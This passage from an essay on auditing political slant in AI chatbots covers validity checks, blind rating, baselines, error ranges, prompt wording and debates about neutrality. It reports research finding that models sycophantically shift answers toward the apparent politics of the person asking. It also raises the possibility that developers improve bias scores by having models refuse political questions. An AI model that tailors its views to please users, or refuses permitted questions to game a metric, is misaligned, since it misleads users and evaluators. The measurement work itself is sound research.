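| University of Copenhagen, 2026 | Party questionnaires; the centre of Danish politics | Denmark | Centre or left of centre, with uneven party recommendations |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The company's rules for an objective answer | Mainly United States | Little bias, no overall direction given |
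| Anthropic, 2025 | The matching request from the other side; equal treatment | Mainly United States | Four of six models at 94% or above, no direction given |

None of these tests put most models on the right. The American finding of a left lean is also hard to attribute to a single method, because readers from both parties saw it and, in the LessWrong post, a milder lean remained without the word limit and the fringe questions.

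The ranking of companies is much less stable. OpenAI's models looked the most slanted to readers in 2025 and to the Post in 2026, yet its model wrote the most balanced texts in the Swedish study. Answer length may explain much of this. The Swedish study allowed texts of several hundred words, and GPT-5.5 also gave both sides far more often without the 30-word limit.

Grok went from the furthest left in late summer 2025 to the most right-leaning answers in June 2026. Readers and reporters judged different versions of Grok, and xAI may have changed the model's politics in between, so the reversal doesn't show that the two groups judge slant differently. Comparing GPT-5's 89% for even-handedness with GPT-5.5's 80% left-only answers has the same problem. Even if both figures came from one version, they wouldn't necessarily conflict, since a model may argue either side well on request and still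 choose the left when a question lets it choose.

Results for a single version are easier to interpret. Vetto, a company that evaluates AI models, tested neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages designed to push a model away from neutrality, with four models as judges. Grok 4.3 ranked first with a pass rate of 72%, although the same version had taken one side in 73% of its answers in the Post's test. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked last with 30%, whereas Gemini had been the most balanced in the Post's test. The term "neutrality" is used for both resisting a persistent user, as in Vetto's test, and presenting both sides in 30 words, as in the Post's, but these are different abilities.

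## What would a defensible measure of AI slant require?

Vetto and the Washington Post rank the chatbots differently, and more data wouldn't reconcile their rankings. An auditor has to define slant before choosing how to score it, and then collect evidence that the scores measure slant as defined. Social scientists have methods for both steps because they have been measuring contested ideas such as ideology and media bias for over fifty years.

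### Name what the score should capture

Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the same kind. They distinguish four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition that a researcher selects from those meanings. The instruments are the tools for applying that definition, such as scoring rules and instructions for raters, and the measurements are the numbers they produce. AI researchers often skip the systematised concept, so it's hard to know what their numbers stand for.

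The background concept of slant includes one-sided claims, loaded wording, omissions, choice of sources and unequal refusals. An auditor could define slant as making a fuller case for one party's position than for the other's when users who don't mention their politics ask about a disputed US policy. A count of cited outlets can't measure slant in this sense. Under this definition, the auditor would sample answers to ordinary questions. To find out whether users can goad a system into partisanship, an auditor would instead need prompts written to provoke it.

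A written definition also separates disputes about values from disputes about method. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Both claims can be true because each side defined fairness differently, and which definition to use isn't a mathematical question. OpenAI and the Media Research Center have a similar disagreement over what counts as political bias, which people can debate without knowing statistics.

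Weak validation is common in AI research, not only in studies of slant. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers recommend measuring the parts of a compound idea separately. For slant, this would mean separate scores for claims, framing, omissions and sources, because right-leaning framing could cancel out left-leaning sources in a single average.

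### Eight checks on the number

Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity and add consistency over time. Applied to slant, with mostly invented examples, they look like this:

| Check | Question | Pass | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Campaign speeches from the two parties land on opposite sides | NewsMax lands left of centre, as in Peterson's copy of the Ad Fontes data |
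| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct? | Separate scores for claims, framing, omissions and sources | A citation count that the auditor presents as a verdict on whole answers |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | Blind readers and party positions put ten models in a similar order | The two orders are unrelated |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid picking up something else? | Adding neutral background to an answer leaves its score unchanged | Longer answers always score further left |
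| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts outside the measure? | People who read answers with left-leaning scores write left-leaning summaries of the issue | The scores say nothing about what readers take away |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it confirm what we already know? | A model with instructions to argue for one party scores on that party's side | The instructions don't move the score |
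| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the score? | Developers restore arguments that their model left out | Developers improve their score by making the model refuse political questions |
| Consistency | Do repeated measurements agree? | The same version gets a similar score a week later | The score changes sides |

No measure will pass all of these perfectly. Jacobs and Wallach call validity "a matter of degree", and Wallach and colleagues add that high-stakes uses call for stronger evidence. A score that could lose a vendor a federal contract therefore needs much more support than one in a blog post.

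Convergent validity is the easiest to misuse. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with measures that nobody has properly validated can create a false sense of security. COMPAS would probably agree with other risk scores that also treat arrests as crimes. Two slant scores that depend on AllSides labels would agree for a similar reason.

The right response depends on which check a measure fails. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) notes that a measure with poor validity may still suit another purpose, while one with poor consistency may be a sound idea that needs better execution. For example, a citation count that fails as a measure of general slant can be a good measure of source choice. If a reader survey's results swing from week to week, surveying more readers may be enough to fix the problem.

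### Score the answer itself, blind

If the claim is about what an AI system writes, raters should read its output. The text should not show the model's name, and it should leave out outlet names and links unless raters are judging the choice of sources. The raters should be split equally between left and right, or among left, centre and right.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Do You Think It's Biased?*, Spinde, Kreuter and colleagues (2021) collected 824 questions from earlier research on how people perceive media bias. They reduced these to 48, tested them with 663 American readers on 190 plain-text articles, and found 21 suitable. Some of the questions they tested concern the strength of the bias, and others its direction. An auditor needs both kinds, because readers could answer "How biased is the article?" the same way for a socialist tract and a nationalist one.

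Their readers leaned liberal on average, and each read one article, with about 3.5 readers per article. That was enough for choosing questions, but an audit that compares political groups needs several readers from each side for every answer. It should also publish each group's average. If Democrats rate an answer −0.2 and Republicans rate it −1.4, the combined score of −0.8 hides the gap between them.

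Human readers are expensive, so many auditors will use a program instead, and they will need to validate that too. Faulborn and colleagues first tried a ready-made program to label whether an answer agreed with a statement, but it did badly. They then trained a better one on 1,320 answers they had labelled by hand, and tested it on 264 others that two people had labelled independently. It scored 0.93 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy when they kept only the labels with a confidence score of at least 90%.

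This method is more careful than most, but it meant discarding about a third of the answers. If the program was least confident about hedged, two-sided answers, discarding them made the models look more opinionated than they are. People could check for this by reading a sample of the discarded answers.

### Fix the baseline and the references in advance

An auditor should choose a baseline before seeing any results and explain why it suits the product. Otherwise the auditor can easily try several baselines and keep the one that gives the preferred verdict.

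An auditor should measure slant against at least two references that rest on different constructs, such as readers' perceptions and the recorded positions of parties. If both indicate a lean to the left, the result is less likely to come from an error peculiar to one of them. If they disagree, the disagreement may itself be a finding. For example, an answer can take a centrist position in language that readers associate with the left.

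### Six verdicts from 100 citations

This example shows what happens when an auditor makes all these choices at once. An assistant cites four outlets 100 times in total, and three raters score those outlets from −6 (left) to +6 (right). All the numbers are invented, including each outlet's share of an ordinary search engine's results for the same questions. The last row gives each rater's 95% error range for a single outlet.

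| Outlet | Citations | Share of search results | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wire service | 40 | 30% | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| National newspaper | 30 | 50% | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| Public broadcaster | 20 | 10% | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Business daily | 10 | 10% | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Error range | | | ±1 | ±1.5 | ±2 |

B rates every outlet one point further right than A does. C has the same centre as A but spreads the outlets twice as far apart. The three sets of ratings correlate perfectly.

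The first baseline is zero. The second is the search engine's mix of outlets, scored with the same rater's numbers. For A, the assistant scores −0.8 and the search results score

0.3 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−2) + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = −1.1

so the assistant is 0.3 points to the right of the search engine.

Next, the auditor carries the rating errors into the result. If an outlet's rating could be off by eᵢ and the errors are independent of one another, the assistant's score could be off by

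√(Σ wᵢ² eᵢ²)

For A this is √(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) × 1 = 0.55. For the comparison with search results, the auditor replaces each share wᵢ with the difference between the assistant's share and the search engine's. This gives √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0²) × 1 = 0.24, because errors in the ratings largely cancel when both sides cite the same outlets. If the auditor declares a lean only when the error range excludes zero, the six verdicts are:

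| Rater | Lean from zero | Verdict | Lean from search results | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.8 ± 0.55 | Left | +0.3 ± 0.24 | Right |
| B | +0.2 ± 0.82 | No clear lean | +0.3 ± 0.37 | No clear lean |
| C | −1.6 ± 1.10 | Left | +0.6 ± 0.49 | Right |

Someone could publish "left", "right" or "no clear lean" from the same 100 citations without an arithmetic error. The whole table is more useful than any one cell because it shows that the verdict against a baseline of zero depends on where the rater puts the centre. It also shows that all three raters put the assistant to the right of the search engine, since the assistant cites the newspaper less.

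This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If A has misplaced the centre, all four errors go the same way and the assistant's score could be off by a full point. A score of −0.8 ± 1 doesn't establish a left lean. A misplaced centre wouldn't affect the comparison with search results.

The 100 citations are also only a sample of what the assistant would cite. Even if they are independent of one another and the search shares are exact, sampling error widens the range for A's second result to +0.3 ± 0.34, which now includes zero, so A loses its verdict of "right". C loses its verdict too. With 1,000 citations, the range for A would narrow to ±0.26, which would restore its verdict. More citations could not narrow the range below the ±0.24 that comes from the ratings.

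### Compare models instead of placing them

Measuring the assistant against a search engine is really a comparison of two systems, and the same mathematics applies to two AI models. Suppose one rater's scores r′ are related to another's by r′ = a + k × r, where a is a constant shift and k a uniform stretch. The difference between the two models' scores is then

S′₁ − S′₂ = k × (S₁ − S₂)

Comparing two assistants using the same rater's scores cancels the shift but not the stretch. A second assistant that gives the four outlets 30, 30, 20 and 20 citations scores −0.5 with A's ratings, +0.5 with B's and −1.0 with C's. The first assistant is 0.3 points further left with A's or B's ratings, but 0.6 points further left with C's. An auditor who ignores gaps smaller than half a point would find a difference only with C's ratings. Dividing each gap by the spread of that rater's scores removes the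 stretch if it is uniform.

The difference between two raters' scores often varies by outlet, which can reverse the order of two AI models even when the raters rank the outlets identically. Suppose rater D ranks the four outlets in the same order as A and agrees with A about the wire service (−1) and the broadcaster (0), but gives the newspaper −4 and the business daily +1. One model splits its citations equally between the newspaper and the business daily, and another cites only the wire service. They score 0 and −1 with A's ratings, which puts the second model further left, but −1.5 and −1 with D's, which puts the first further left.

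Comparing models is still usually easier to defend than placing one on a scale, but it requires re-scoring with several raters.

### Vary the prompt and the apparent user

Changing a prompt's wording can reverse the measured slant. Faulborn and colleagues found that one base version of Llama 2 scored as moderately left when the prompt began "Give your opinion on the provided statement", but strongly right when it began "Please respond to the provided statement".

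Who seems to be asking can matter even more. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. They kept each question the same and changed only the introduction:

| Introduction | Share of questions on which the model answered more like Democrats |
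| --- | --- |
| None | 70% to 77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question" | 85% to 93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" | 14% to 43% |

Their explanation is that models adapt to the person who appears to be asking, and that a bare questionnaire looks like it comes from an academic. In a follow-up without an introduction, 75% of the models' responses named the answer Democrats prefer as the one the person asking wanted. If this explanation is right, a standard audit partly measures how a model adapts its answers to the auditor.

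The effect is large and appears in all six models. The explanation is less certain, because "as a conservative Republican" could also work as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel argue against this partly because the models that started furthest left shifted the most to the right (a correlation of 0.80). But that pattern would also appear if all six simply followed an instruction and ended up in roughly the same place, since the models that started furthest left had the furthest to move.

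They also tried three introductions that stated no politics, from a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American", on 30 of the questions. The student's made almost no difference, and the other two moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as the conservative one did. So an audit with no introduction may be reasonably accurate for nonpartisan users but a poor guide to the answers a declared conservative gets. A defensible audit would report separate scores for users with no stated politics, left-wing users and right-wing users, and the range of scores across wordings.

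### Test the measure on known slants

Before trusting a measure on a model of unknown slant, an auditor can try it on one with a known slant. The simplest way to get such a model is to tell it which side to take. Debevc and colleagues did this with eight models, gave them the Political Compass test, and calculated the share of answers that pointed in the requested direction. A model that answered regardless of what the statements said would score 50%.

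When the largest Gemma model was told to answer as a left-wing libertarian, 84% of its economic answers and 94% of its social ones fit the role, so it clearly passed. The smallest Gemma model had seemed to answer at random without a role, and when given one, 50% of its answers fit whichever side it was assigned.

When instructed to answer as a left-wing authoritarian, the models other than the smallest averaged 74% on the economic axis but 48% on the social axis. Either the models didn't adopt the authoritarian half of the role or the quiz failed to register it, and Debevc and colleagues leave the cause open. Readers who don't know the instruction could help settle this by judging free-text answers written under it. If they recognised the authoritarianism, the quiz would probably be at fault.

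Models that play a role may produce caricatures, and a measure that detects caricatures could still miss the mild slant of an ordinary answer. A finer test would delete one argument, then a second, from one side of a balanced answer. Each deletion should shift the score slightly, and deletions from the other side should shift it about as much in the opposite direction.

### Rule out reliability, topic and length

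A good measure should also stay the same when only something nonpolitical changes. Jacobs and Wallach describe a health-care program that chose patients for extra help by predicting their future costs. Costs depend on access to care as well as need, so the program partly measured access. In one analysis, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. An outlet-based slant score could partly measure reliability in the same way.

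An auditor can check whether a source's reliability affects the slant score by replacing a cited source with one that is equally partisan but less reliable. To check the effect of length, the auditor can add neutral background to an answer, or run the test with and without a word limit, which made a large difference in the Post's test. The auditor can also report scores for crime, health care and immigration separately. Otherwise, a model may appear to have moved left only because the second audit asked more questions about the climate.

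### Record versions, and use local references

Ratings and models both change, so an audit without dates is hard to interpret a year later. The auditor should record the date, the model's version, its standing instructions and whether web search was on, and keep the full answers and a copy of the ratings. Anyone can then re-score the old answers with new ratings to distinguish changes in the model from changes in the ratings.

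If an auditor publishes its questions, developers may train on them, even in good faith. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some private. The auditor could publish most of the questions and check from time to time that the private ones give similar results.

Translating an American reference isn't enough to make it suitable for use outside the United States. Debevc and colleagues found the same broad pattern of scores across the 14 languages they tried, but a quiz translated into Slovenian still covers the original's political issues and uses its political centre.

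Chen and Elderson Nosti use votes in national parliaments and place models and parties on a common map based on the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists estimate where European parties stand. With such a map, an auditor can say that a model votes more like one party than another without converting either into American terms. Votes are also a flawed reference, since parties sometimes vote tactically and parliaments vote only on what reaches the floor.

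### Does a neutral point exist?

Some critics would say that this care is wasted because there is no neutral point to measure from. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the middle of the spectrum isn't neutral, because moderate views are political positions too, and that staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. It also argues that neutrality can't be judged by an answer's consequences or the intentions behind it, because nobody can fully predict the consequences or be certain of the intentions.

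*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) adds an argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects, and considered neutral effects impossible. A chatbot that gives equal space to both sides of a tax debate may still help one side more, for instance if users are less familiar with that side's arguments.

These arguments are convincing against claims such as "this system is neutral" or "this system is 0.8 points from neutral" made without a stated baseline. They are much weaker against narrower claims. The point about intentions doesn't affect a definition of slant based on what a system writes. And one doesn't need a neutral point to establish that a system refuses one side's requests twice as often as the other's, or that a new version cites fewer conservative outlets than the previous one.

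Fisher and colleagues end up somewhere similar. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Several can be tested directly. Under "uniform neutrality", for instance, a system M should give about the same answer to a question x whatever it knows about the user:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where K and L are two sets of information about users. "Reasonable pluralism" requires an answer to include every reasonable view. An auditor can check that against a list, although people will argue about what belongs on it.

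Approximations of neutrality can conflict. "Reflective neutrality" means giving users a system that matches their own politics. The six models that moved to the right for a conservative Republican were not uniformly neutral, but they partly achieved reflective neutrality. A government buyer who wants "neutral" AI therefore has to specify which kind, and can then check whether the system provides it.

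Equal treatment also shouldn't be the only goal. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information can differ between political viewpoints, so a system could become more even-handed by repeating weak claims. Auditors should report accuracy alongside any balance score.

### What a cheap study can still report

The other objection is that hardly anyone could carry out an audit if every audit had to satisfy every requirement. Wallach and colleagues concede that getting AI researchers to adopt their framework would take a lot of work, but they reply that writing down assumptions is easy for people who have already thought about them, and that outside experts are most worth consulting when the stakes are high. Bean and colleagues don't expect any benchmark to meet every item on their checklist. They suggest publishing the checklist with an explanation for each item skipped, and point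 out that a small, well-chosen set of questions can be more valid than a large, convenient one.

A modest study might draw 100 questions at random from a log of real users' questions about politics, put them to one version of a model and save the answers. Two readers from each party would then label every answer, blind, as favouring the left, the right or neither. If 60 answers favoured the left, the margin of error from the choice of questions would be about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish OpenAI's model, which took only the left's side in 80% of its answers in the Post's test, from Gemini, which did so in 7%, but not Claude, at 43%, from Grok, at 40%.

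The researcher could report that readers from both parties thought about 60% of the answers the model gave to these questions on this date favoured the left. The researcher could also report how often the two pairs of readers disagreed. The study couldn't establish how far the model is from neutral, why it leans, or how it would answer a user who had stated their politics. If the researcher publishes the answers, someone with a larger budget can have more readers score them.
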